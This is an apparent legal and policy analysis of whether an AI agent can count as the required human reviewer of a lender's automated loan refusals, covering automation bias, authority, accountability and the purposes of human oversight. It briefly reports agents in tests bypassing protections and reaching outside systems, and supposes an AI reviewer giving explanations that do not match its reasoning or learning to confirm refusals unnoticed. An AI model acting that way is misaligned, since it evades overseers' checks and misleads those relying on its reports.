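Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that human oversight policies have a basic flaw. *Humanwashing* quotes his claim that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Green was writing about policies that restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. His argument goes roughly like this:

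1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. That condition protects people only if the overseer can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this reliably.
4. So the policies give little protection, while making flawed algorithms look acceptable and helping agencies to avoid responsibility.

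Defenders of human review mostly dispute step 3. They can argue that people review badly under bad conditions, which lenders and employers could improve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that lists what an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. Training, lighter workloads and better interfaces address different needs on that list.

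The evidence for training is mixed. Faulty advice still affected the Pakistani physicians after the 20-hour course, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The consultation study cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are also trained in AI literacy. But that training may help doctors use correct advice without helping them resist wrong advice, which a reviewer especially needs to do.

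Wilson and colleagues tested something similar to the bias training that some employers use. Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. They chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often. But none of the direct comparisons between conditions was statistically significant, so the test is a promising but unproven remedy.

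*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the EU act's reference to automation bias. The experiments give some reason to doubt that the awareness the act calls for will be enough. The European professionals had heard that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as the fair one.

The case for workload limits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. An officer can't study a twenty-minute file in 2.4 minutes. But none of the trials described here gave some reviewers more time than others, so they don't show how much extra time would improve review. Having enough time also doesn't ensure that reviewers analyze a case. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' study spent around nine minutes on each case, and access to the model still didn't significantly improve their scores.

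Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 test answers that an AI had graded and 20 minutes to check them, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. At the lender, this approach would resemble reviewing the 400 files near the cut-off, with the same gain in mistakes caught and the same legal gap.

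*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's reasoning does not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. The generic AI influenced the European professionals even though they saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

Changing the order of work may be more promising. The lender could have an officer reach a provisional decision from the application before seeing A's score. The hiring experiment indirectly supports this, because participants showed no racial preference in the round where they worked alone. But it didn't test whether people stick to an independent judgement once they see a recommendation, and the new order would take longer than approving A's refusals.

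Chiodo and colleagues make a more theoretical case for involving people earlier. They distinguish between a person who can only stop the machine, one who makes a single choice at the end, and one who contributes repeatedly along the way. At the lender, an officer in the third role might decide how to average a seasonal income, let A recalculate, and then question the new result. They think repeated involvement has the greatest potential for safety but makes the process less predictable and harder to explain.

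None of these replies fully answers Green, because he asks for evidence that a given form of oversight works before anyone relies on it. A lender could collect this evidence by planting files with known mistakes among the real ones. If its officers caught 20 of 50 planted mistakes, it could estimate that they catch about 40%, with a plausible range of roughly 28% to 54%. It could then change the workload or the interface and measure again.

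### Whether human weakness makes AI review count

The lawyer can now argue from human weakness:

1. The law accepts loan officers as reviewers.
2. Officers often skip files or defer to A.
3. B reads every file and catches more mistakes.
4. So the law should accept B's review as well.

The law does not accept the officers in step 2 as reviewers. An officer who approves a refusal without analysing the file fails the test, so the decision still counts as automated, as it does for the ICO's red candidates. No rule then gives the role to the next best reviewer.

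The requirement that a will have two witnesses is similar. If one witness was looking at a phone during the signing, the will may be invalid. A camera that recorded the whole signing doesn't count as the second witness, even though its record is better.

The lawyer can narrow the argument to officers who do analyse the file and still get it wrong. These officers meet the legal requirement, so if they caught 30 mistakes and B caught 80, following the law would produce the worse result. This is a serious complaint about the rules, but it is a reason for lawmakers to change them, perhaps by adding a minimum accuracy rate.

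Step 3 also needs separate evidence, because studies of humans can't show that B catches more mistakes. Goh and colleagues' result doesn't show this either, since their model made diagnoses rather than checking another model's. If A and B share errors, a thorough B might leave in place many of the same refusals as a careless officer would.

The lender is also partly responsible for the officers' poor performance in step 2, because it chose to give five officers 1,000 files a day and to show them A's refusal first. Its argument for replacing them would be much stronger if it had tried reasonable workloads, had officers judge each file before seeing A's decision, measured the results, and found that B still did better.

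Green's critique doesn't lead to the lawyer's conclusion either. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Under that standard, the lender would also have to show that B works, and evidence that the officers were failing would count against using A until something better was in place.

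A UK lender that trusts B more than it trusts its officers can use B without winning this argument. It could accept that its decisions are solely automated, provide the required safeguards, and have B check all 1,000 refusals.

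## Authority: the power to change a decision and the duty to answer for it

A reviewer who finds a mistake in a file must also be able to correct it. Agent B can enter a correction in the loan record, but "authority" can mean three things.

### Permission, delegated power and answerability

A reviewer has technical permission if the loan system lets it change a decision. It has delegated power if the lender lets those changes stand, so that an applicant whose refusal is reversed gets the loan. It is answerable if someone can question it about a decision and discipline or sue it for a bad one.

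A loan officer usually has the system access to change a decision, the power to change it, and the duty to answer for it, but other staff may have only one or two of these. The lender's database engineer can turn any refusal into an approval by editing the record, but the lender would undo the change as soon as it noticed. A credit manager who is locked out of the system has the power to reverse a refusal but can't enter the reversal. A branch director may have to answer for a refusal that someone else made.

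The lender can give B technical permission with little more than a service account. It can also delegate power to B by adopting B's reversals as its own decisions. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports the UK regulator's view that organisations can control what an agent may do and what information it can access. B therefore has as much power as the lender gives it, for as long as the lender chooses.

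B can't be answerable the way an officer is. A manager can ask B why it confirmed a refusal, and B will produce an explanation, though it may not match how B reached the result. But B has no salary or career to lose, and an applicant can't sue it, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The lender can retrain B or switch it off, which may prevent further mistakes but doesn't help an applicant already harmed by one.

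It is less clear that the law requires the reviewer to be answerable. California's test mentions only the authority to make or change the decision. An ICO blog post quotes European guidance under which the reviewer should have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". Because the guidance lists authority and capability separately, being able to edit the record is probably not enough. But neither word clearly means that the reviewer must be open to discipline or a lawsuit, so a critic who insists on this adds a condition to the text.

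### Whether B's review is the lender's review

The lawyer can try to avoid the question of B's own authority by arguing that B's acts are legally the lender's. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under its section 9, an electronic record is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". The official comment explains that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which it calls the person's "tool". The Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* adds "or the person's electronic agent" to the statutory text itself. So if the lender's computer orders 500 office chairs, the lender must pay for them even if no employee saw the order.

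Applied to loan reviews, the argument runs:

1. The acts of a software agent are legally the acts of whoever uses it.
2. B is the lender's software agent.
3. So when B reviews a refusal, the lender reviews it.
4. The lender has the authority to change its own decisions, and it answers for them.
5. So a reviewer with authority has reviewed the refusal.

The main reply is that attribution settles who is bound by an act, not whether a human took part in it. According to the model law's introduction, machines bind their users "regardless of whether human review of a particular transaction has occurred". The rule exists because human review may be missing. Justia's *2016 California Code* (2016) likewise defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review by an individual", and the federal definition that OpenJurist reproduces describes a program that acts without review "at the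 time of the action or response". By calling B an electronic agent, the lawyer nearly concedes that no individual reviewed the refusal.

In one of the drafters' examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier. The supplier is bound whether its own computer accepts the order or an employee reviews and accepts it. Both sides of the transaction are automated in the first case, but only the carmaker's side is in the second.

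The model law gives people extra protection when they deal with a machine. If a borrower types 10,000 instead of 1,000 into a loan form and the software offers no chance to correct the mistake, the borrower can escape its effect by promptly telling the lender and returning the money unused. The drafters reasoned that people dealing with each other are more likely to catch such a mistake before anyone acts on it. The lender is still responsible for its software.

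The federal law on electronic transactions, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, also removes requirements that contracts or records be on paper but otherwise leaves people's rights and obligations under other laws unchanged. For example, it lets a notary sign electronically, but the signature must still come from the person authorised to act as notary. A rule that requires a human reviewer would likewise still apply.

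The argument would also mean that no company's decision ever counts as automated. A is the lender's software too, so A's refusal is as much the lender's act as B's review is. If attribution to the lender were enough for human involvement, A's refusal would meet the requirement without B. And because the lender is a company, attributing B's review to it still doesn't supply a human reviewer.

### Reviewers with limited authority

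A reviewer whose reversals normally stand may still have less authority than it seems to have. California requires that reviewers be able to change the decision "based on their analysis", and a lender can interfere with that ability in several ways. We set aside for now the fact that B isn't human.

Suppose the lender worries that B will malfunction and limits it to reversing 2% of refusals, or 20 a day. On the earlier figures without shared errors, B would otherwise reverse 125 of the 1,000 refusals, of which 80 were wrong and 45 were correct. If B takes the files in order, it will reach the cap after about 160, having corrected about 13 wrong refusals instead of 80. It can read the other 840 files but can't change the decisions, so it has no authority over them.

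The lender could have B read every file first and then reverse the 20 refusals it rates most likely to be wrong. This might correct a few more mistakes, but some applicants would stay refused only because 20 others had clearer cases. B's analysis of an applicant's file would no longer determine the outcome alone. An officer with the same cap would have the same problem. It would be safer to guard against a malfunction by pausing the queue at the twenty-first reversal until an officer had checked what B was doing.

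Now suppose there is no cap, but the lender can retune B if it reverses too many refusals. B reverses 125 refusals on Monday, and that night the lender adjusts it to reverse about 40 a day. If Monday's reversals stand, B had the power to make them. If the lender runs Monday's files through the adjusted version and uses the new answers instead, B's original decisions took effect only if the lender accepted the result.

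Tuesday is harder to judge, because B can act on its analysis but the lender has changed how B analyses files. Employers influence their officers' judgement too. It seems legitimate for a lender to tell a reviewer to average seasonal income over the year, since that only guides how the reviewer reads a file. But if the lender makes an adjustment only to reduce reversals, it is telling the reviewer what to conclude. An officer given such an instruction could object or report it, whereas B would probably just apply it. An outsider could tell the two kinds of change apart only if the lender recorded each adjustment and the reason for it.

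A junior officer may have full authority on paper but be afraid to use it. Suppose the lender cuts an officer's bonus whenever the officer reverses a refusal and the borrower later defaults. The officer loses nothing by wrongly confirming a refusal, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Even an officer who is 90% sure that a refusal was a mistake does better financially by confirming it.

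Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the UK regulator's view at the time that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. California's test doesn't mention penalties, so the officer might satisfy it if it is read literally. But an officer who confirms a refusal just to keep a bonus hasn't based the decision on the analysis. The lender can still discipline officers for careless reversals, provided it looks just as hard for careless confirmations.

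B could learn to favour confirming refusals, much as the officer did, even though it has no bonus to protect. This would happen if the lender trained it with a penalty for every reversal that ends in default and none for a wrong refusal. The lack of a bonus, which the lawyer might cite in B's favour, therefore wouldn't guarantee a better review, and there would be no unhappy employee to tell anyone about the problem.

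In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Under these guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone for the job, but it can't easily see whether that person was able to overturn the output.

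### The UK regulator on autonomous agents

When B makes a mistake, the lender might argue that B acted on its own. The ICO rejected that kind of defence on 8 October 2026, after asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The same principle would stop the lender from disowning B's decisions, although Nevinson wasn't talking about AI reviewers.

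It may be harder to say which company has to answer. UK data protection law places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The ICO's report on agentic AI lists the difficulty of assigning these roles along the supply chain as one of the technology's new risks. If the lender rents B from a vendor, the lender is probably the controller for the loan decisions. But the vendor may also become a controller if it uses applicants' files to improve its product. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a consultation that covered who counts as the controller when companies use agents. The responses will feed into the statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

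### The moral crumple zone

A person who had little control over an automated decision may still take the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system had misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin attributes the distraction to how people's attention fades when they passively watch a machine that usually works. The case fits the idea imperfectly, since the driver's job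 was to watch the road. Social workers who use predictive tools may be in a worse position, because people blame them for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing the tool's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Each of the lender's five officers signs 200 refusals a day. If a journalist discovers that A has been refusing qualified applicants, the lender can point to the signatures.

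Htin concludes that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. That is convincing when the task is beyond human ability, such as checking an AI that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. But an officer can check a loan file in twenty minutes, and the lender has made the task unworkable by allowing only 2.4 minutes. The review rules also don't penalise the officer, since the duties that follow from an inadequate review fall on the lender.

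The Learned Hand formula, the test for negligence that Htin uses, also suggests that the lender is at fault. It treats someone as negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose officers cost 30 an hour, so the extra 17.6 minutes per file cost 8.80. One refusal in ten is wrong, and a careful officer catches 80% of those. If a hurried officer catches none, the extra time has an 8% chance of correcting a mistake. It is therefore worth paying for if a wrong refusal costs the applicant more than 8.80 / 0.08, or 110. Only the lender can provide that time, because the officer doesn't set the workload. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, so an applicant might still lose the case.

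### Who answers when B is wrong

Replacing the officers with B would take them out of the crumple zone, since none of them would have to sign 200 refusals a day. But the blame could fall on another employee with little control, such as the engineer who entered B's settings on a manager's orders. It could also fall on no one, if the lender blames the vendor's model and the vendor blames the lender's settings. Attribution and the ICO's position make it hard for the lender to escape legal responsibility this way, but they don't guarantee that anyone at the lender can explain why a particular applicant was refused.

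Htin would put more of the burden on developers. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.

The lender could also ask B's vendor to promise a payment whenever B fails. Bauer models such promises for companies that sell human backup for AI, and the arithmetic carries over. If a failure costs v, and the client can prove only some failures, the promised payment L must satisfy

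L ≥ v / (θ₀(1 − ξκ))

Here θ₀ is the basic chance of proving a failure, ξ is how heavily the checking system and the system it checks rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of AI errors that the two systems have in common. If a failure costs 1,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the payment must be at least 2,000. If shared errors make ξκ equal to 0.5, the client can prove only a quarter, and the payment must be at least 4,000. A court may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the loss. Even if it enforced the payment, the money would go to the lender, not the applicant.

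More simply, the lender could make one senior manager answerable for B. To keep that manager from becoming another crumple zone, the lender would have to let them see B's error rates, approve every change to its settings, and stop it without asking permission. The manager's power would then match the blame, but the refusals would still count as automated in California and the UK because the manager would not have opened any applicant's file.

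## Purpose: what lawmakers and theorists want the human for

Even if "human" ordinarily means a person, the lender's lawyer can argue that agent B does what lawmakers wanted the person to do. Courts often consider a law's purpose when they interpret it, especially in the EU. B's accuracy won't help the lawyer if lawmakers wanted something only a person can provide. Lawmakers wrote down some of their reasons, and scholars have supplied many others.

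### What the European Commission wrote

France restricted automated decisions in a 1978 data protection law. The EU followed with its 1995 Data Protection Directive, the forerunner of the GDPR. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes two reasons the European Commission gave for such restrictions while the directive was still a draft.

In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect a person's interest in "participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him". It feared that powerful institutions would make decisions about people using only their "data shadow", leaving them unable to influence the outcome. In 1992 it added that a machine's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

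The Commission's 1992 reason describes automation bias, and its remedy was to keep human judgement in the decision. It wrote that data processing could aid a decision but "cannot be the end of the matter". The lawyer might use the 1992 reason in B's favour, since B seems to be the better protection if officers defer to A and B doesn't. But a lender that replaced its officers with B would be giving up the responsibility that the Commission wanted people to keep.

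The Commission also said that a lender could approve loans on a score alone. If the score was too low, the lender had to protect the applicant's interests, which it could do by postponing its final answer until it had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. B could hardly make such a study, but the Commission offered it only as an example of a safeguard.

The final directive gave a different example, "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view", and didn't mention a human. Under that wording, the lawyer could have argued that an applicant might put a point of view to B. The GDPR ruled out much of this argument in 2016 by adding an explicit right to human intervention.

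Bygrave quotes two passages and writes that one can "read into" them a concern that data profiles will alienate people and threaten their dignity. The inference is reasonable, but neither passage mentions dignity, so a court has less reason to rely on it than on the reasons the Commission gave.

The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, only partly explain what the human is for. Recital 71, which the EU's Court of Justice quoted in the SCHUFA case (CJEU, 2023), gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" without human intervention as its first example of an objectionable decision. This is almost exactly what A does. The recital doesn't explain what a human would add. But it deals with accuracy separately, by telling businesses to use sound statistical methods and minimise errors, and it groups human intervention with the rights to express a view and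 challenge the decision. This suggests that the human is there for more than accuracy. The regulators' 2018 guidelines don't settle the human's purpose either, because their warning against fabricating human involvement is about evasion.

### Reducing risk in the AI Act and California

The AI Act focuses more on risk. Under Article 14, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act requires two people to verify a biometric match because, according to Recital 73, a wrong match has serious consequences. If software prevented more wrong matches than a second person did, the lawyer could argue that it served this purpose better.

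Gaube and colleagues, however, describe human oversight under Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. B is a technical safeguard. On that reading, adding B would reduce the risk left for the human to deal with, but B wouldn't count as the human overseer.

The act, too, is concerned with more than accuracy. Recital 27 describes human oversight partly in terms of respect for dignity and personal autonomy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, inferred from the draft act that its oversight requirement had both corrective and dignitary goals. They found it odd that lawmakers had used a product-safety framework for harms to fundamental rights.

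The California Privacy Protection Agency described the use of automated decisionmaking technology without human involvement as "a higher-risk use". It added that using the technology this way for significant decisions significantly affects consumers, but did not explain how a human reduces the risk. Because the agency identified the higher-risk use by the absence of a human, a lender that used only A and B would still be in that category, even if the lawyer argued that the risk is one of wrong refusals and that B reduces it.

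The agency didn't rely on the reviewer to deal with every risk. When commenters warned about bias, it pointed to discrimination law and to the risk assessments that businesses must carry out.

### Nine roles for the human

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want a human in the loop to do. They list nine possible roles, which can overlap, and don't claim the list is complete. The table applies the roles to the lender. The judgements about B are this report's inferences from B's abilities, not the paper's.

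| Role | What the officer is there to do | Could B do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances and counter bias | Largely for plain errors, in part for the rest |
| Resilience | Take over or stop A when it malfunctions | In part |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the refusal | In part |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the applicant as a person | In part at most |
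| Accountability | Answer for the refusal | No |
| Stand-in | Show that the lender has done something about automation, or represent human values | Only the first |
| Friction | Slow the process down | In part |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | No |
| Interface | Help the applicant deal with the system | Largely |

**Corrective.** Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review exactly. The 44% error rate leaves a lot of room for B to do better than the human reviewers.

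Allowing for unusual circumstances is harder. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical system assumes that a patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. B could correct this mistake if the file mentioned the patient's religion, or if B requested that information. Correcting bias is harder still when B has learned the same bias as A.

**Resilience.** An AI reviewer could pause the queue if the deciding system's refusals suddenly doubled. But if the same company hosts both systems, one outage could stop them both, while a human officer could still read a paper file.

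**Justificatory.** B can write clear reasons for a refusal, but they may not match how A reached it. An officer who doesn't understand A has the same problem. Applicants may also be less willing to accept a machine's reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the data came from a third party or had been gathered for that decision. A lender worried about legitimacy might gain more by changing where it gets its data than by choosing an officer over B.

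**Accountability.** B isn't answerable for a refusal. An officer is, but may end up as a moral crumple zone for the lender.

**Stand-in.** B could be evidence that the lender had taken some precaution. But it couldn't represent other people in the process, which Crootof and colleagues consider part of the role. They suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as stand-ins, whether or not they achieve anything else.

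Human review creates **friction** by making automated decisions more expensive. If every 1,000 refusals require 42 officers, a lender may automate fewer of them. B is cheap and removes that limit, so anyone who wants the law to slow the spread of automated decisions has a reason to reject it. Delay alone requires neither B nor an officer, because the lender could program it into its system.

**"Warm body".** The 42 jobs matter to the officers whether or not those jobs help applicants. Crootof and colleagues warn that people often defend such jobs by claiming humans are needed to correct errors. Lawmakers who accept that claim too quickly may overlook other ways to reduce errors, such as requiring better algorithms.

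**Interface.** B could explain the form, turn an applicant's story into the information A needs, and describe the result in the applicant's own language. Some people would still rather hear bad news from a person.

The powers a law gives the reviewer can indicate which role lawmakers intended. Crootof and colleagues point out that a reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who only justifies the result needs to understand it. California's test for human involvement requires the reviewer to analyse the output and be able to change the decision, but not to speak to the applicant or give reasons. This role looks mostly corrective, so the lawyer's argument from purpose is stronger in California than under the GDPR.

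### Dignity

Crootof and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, making important decisions about people by machine reduces them to their data, and having a human decide shows them respect. B can't provide that respect, however well it reviews the file. In the weak version, the human shows respect by doing something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the applicant contest the refusal, and B could do some of this too.

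Hurried officers are a problem for the strong version, because someone who spends 2.4 minutes comparing a score with a cut-off also treats the applicant as data. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do". That clerk's presence does not seem to make the process more respectful. It may make things worse if it leads people to believe that someone with the power to help has considered their case.

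A defender can reply that respect requires a human who pays attention, and that the lender should give its officers time to do so. This is a good reply, but it concedes that a human's presence is not enough. It also leaves a conflict between respecting applicants by giving them a human's attention and respecting them by correcting wrong refusals. If officers correct 10 of the 100 wrong refusals and B corrects 80, the lender has to explain to the other 70 people why it used a human reviewer when B would have corrected their refusals.

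### Being heard

The Commission's 1990 concern about participation suggests a more specific argument:

1. People should be able to influence decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They can do so only if the decision-maker takes in what they say, including things the form doesn't ask about.
3. Taking this in requires understanding what their situation is like.
4. Only another human can understand that.
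5. So a human should hear them before the decision becomes final.

For the second step to work, applicants have to know what the lender believes about them. Crootof and colleagues connect the legitimacy of a legal system with people's ability to tell their own story, which requires knowing the story they have to answer. Bygrave gives the example of a bank's program that ignores some details of a person's life and offers a smaller loan than the person should get. Unaware of this, the person is happy with the offer and never objects, so a sympathetic listener wouldn't help.

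The fourth step is the most disputed. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while caring for a dying parent. An officer who has been through something similar may understand why the applicant stopped opening the post. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues wrote that algorithms lack humans' tacit knowledge and so miss parts of human decision-making that are hard to put into words. But current language models can explain in detail how grief might lead to missed payments. The fourth step is therefore easier to defend by arguing that real understanding requires having feelings, or having lived through a loss, than by arguing that B couldn't work out what the letter means.

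The lawyer can then challenge the third step. The applicant needs the letter to change the decision when it should, and the lender can test this by giving B files that are identical except for the letter. If B responds appropriately more often than the officers do, applicants have more influence over B's decisions than over the officers'. But some people also want a hearing so that a person will acknowledge what happened to them, even if the answer is still no. Others might find it easier to tell a program about debts they're ashamed of.

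A hurried officer doesn't hear anyone either, but a hurried review probably fails the legal tests, so it is fairer to compare B with an officer who has enough time.

A more serious limit to this argument is that California's and the UK's tests for human involvement both let an officer review a refusal without contacting the applicant, who then isn't heard. The argument therefore supports a human reviewer much more strongly on appeal, when the applicant can send new information or explain what happened.

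### Trading places

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a different argument, based on democratic equality. In a 2019 article on AI and judging, they argue that a judge should be someone who could stand in the judged person's place. They call this role-reversibility. Roughly, the argument goes:

1. In a democracy, citizens govern themselves as equals.
2. So those who judge others should be exposed to the same kind of judgement, including its effects.
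3. An AI system can't go to prison or lose its home.
4. So an AI system shouldn't judge citizens, however accurate it is.

Someone who could be put on trial has a reason to take the defendant's position seriously. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, supports the article's argument. It describes the common humanity of judge and litigant as reflecting democracy, and adds that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automated judgement. That comparison is suggestive, but authoritarian governments also use human judges, so it doesn't show that automated judgement is inherently undemocratic.

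*On Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) replies directly to the 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. It accepts that human judges must be able to trade places with the people they judge, but argues that this requirement serves further ends that AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear, an AI judge with no interests of its own might not need the same restraint.

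That reply helps B less than it might help an AI judge. B may have no interests of its own, but the lender it works for does, and the managers who choose B's settings could favour the lender. Those managers could restore some of the restraint by putting their own loan applications through A and B on the same terms as everyone else's.

It also isn't clear how realistic it must be that the decision-maker and the applicant could trade places. A citizen who decides asylum claims will probably never need asylum, and a well-paid loan officer may never need the kind of loan that A refuses. If a remote possibility is enough, an officer who approves every refusal without reading it meets the condition as well as a careful one does. If the officer has to imagine being the applicant, the argument requires the reviewer to meet a standard of attention as well as be human.

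The argument is also weaker outside the courts, because a private lender doesn't exercise the power of the state. Crootof and colleagues think the case for a human depends on the context. They suggest keeping judges central to criminal sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately, whereas no one is owed a human decision about whether to intercept an incoming missile. A loan refusal is somewhere in between. It can prevent someone from buying a home, but the applicant may be able to try another lender.

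### How far purpose supports a human reviewer

The Commission's explanations support the plain reading of "human" most strongly when someone wants to contest a lender's refusal. The Commission wanted people to take part in important decisions and officials to remain responsible for them, and the GDPR later added an explicit provision for human intervention. California's agency gave a less specific reason, so the plain reading there depends more on the rule's wording than on its purpose.

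Some scholars doubt that purpose can support much. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) criticises the "human exceptionalism" behind EU technology law and says it is unclear whether human intervention brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* argues that the usual goals of better performance, human agency and clear responsibility are hard to show in practice. Like the evidence of careless officers, these doubts are a better reason for lawmakers to change the rules than for a court to accept B.

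The purpose of human review does support using B as an extra check, especially on files that no officer would otherwise read. The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further and argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may sometimes be better than a right to a human one. The Commission's 1992 explanation supports a more limited role for B. The Commission allowed lenders to approve loans automatically and wanted human judgement to play a larger part where the danger to the person was greater. By that reasoning, the lender could let B approve applications that A had wrongly refused, and send the refusals that B confirmed to an officer.

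Under the earlier figures that assume no shared errors, B would reverse 125 of the 1,000 refusals, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Reading the other 875 at twenty minutes each would take about 292 hours, or a full day for 37 officers. If the officers caught 80% of the 20 remaining mistakes, the lender would correct 96 of the 100 wrong refusals, compared with 80 if 42 officers worked without B. But the lender would need only five fewer officers, and B would also approve 45 applications that A had been right to refuse. In California, B's approvals would still count as automated decisions, because the rules cover providing a loan as well as denying one.

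## Human reviewers who rely on AI: how much help the rules allow

The lender could keep its loan officers as the legal reviewers of A's 1,000 daily refusals and give agent B part of their work. B might summarise each file, recommend a decision, pick out the doubtful cases, or review every refusal while the officers check a sample.

B can greatly reduce the number of officers needed. A careful review takes an officer twenty minutes, so 1,000 files a day need 42 officers working eight hours each. Suppose half of that time goes on finding documents and copying out figures, and B takes over that work. The officers then spend ten minutes on each file, or about 167 hours a day in total, which requires 21 officers. If they read only B's summaries and spend three minutes on each, the total falls to 50 hours, or 7 officers.

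### AI summarises the file and an officer decides

California requires the reviewer to analyse A's output and any other relevant information. The lender's lawyer can argue that reading a summary is enough, because the rule refers to information rather than documents and a summary contains information. Executives who approve a merger after reading a briefing are likewise considered to have reviewed the deal.

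But whoever writes the summary chooses what goes into it. Suppose B writes, correctly, that an applicant's income fell to 1,900 a month in the autumn, but leaves out a letter in which the employer explains that the applicant was on parental leave and is now back on full pay. An officer who reads only the summary will uphold the refusal without knowing about the letter. B has decided what was relevant, which is a large part of analysing a file.

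So an officer who reads only the summary may meet California's test if the summary contains everything that matters, but probably fails it if something important is missing. Without opening the file, the officer can't tell whether anything important is missing.

Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have formed the same judgement by independent means, or whether the judgement depends on how the machine has represented the case. This is a matter of degree. An officer who uses B's summary as an index and opens the payslips it points to is still forming an independent view, while one who has only the summary depends on B's account of the applicant.

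In the UK, the ICO wants the reviewer to understand the system's limitations. If B's summaries shape the result, the reviewer presumably needs to know what B tends to leave out. Colorado is stricter on appeal, where reviewers must consider the primary evidence, so a summary isn't enough.

Colorado has a separate exclusion that might still cover B. It applies to technology used solely to summarise or organise information, without producing a score, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome. B would easily qualify if it only listed monthly incomes, but it might not if it used the phrase "unstable income", which is arguably a classification. These exclusions help the lender only with its duties over B, since A still scores the applicants.

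The state nearly adopted a much simpler rule, which the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed in August. It read, in full, "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review." ADMT is the act's term for automated technology, so a tool that the act excludes from that term could presumably still have helped. The same draft let the reviewer read surprisingly little. In one example, a store's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence.

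According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the attorney general revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on 19 November. The August ban is therefore not itself the law, so the lender would have to check the final wording before letting B help with appeals.

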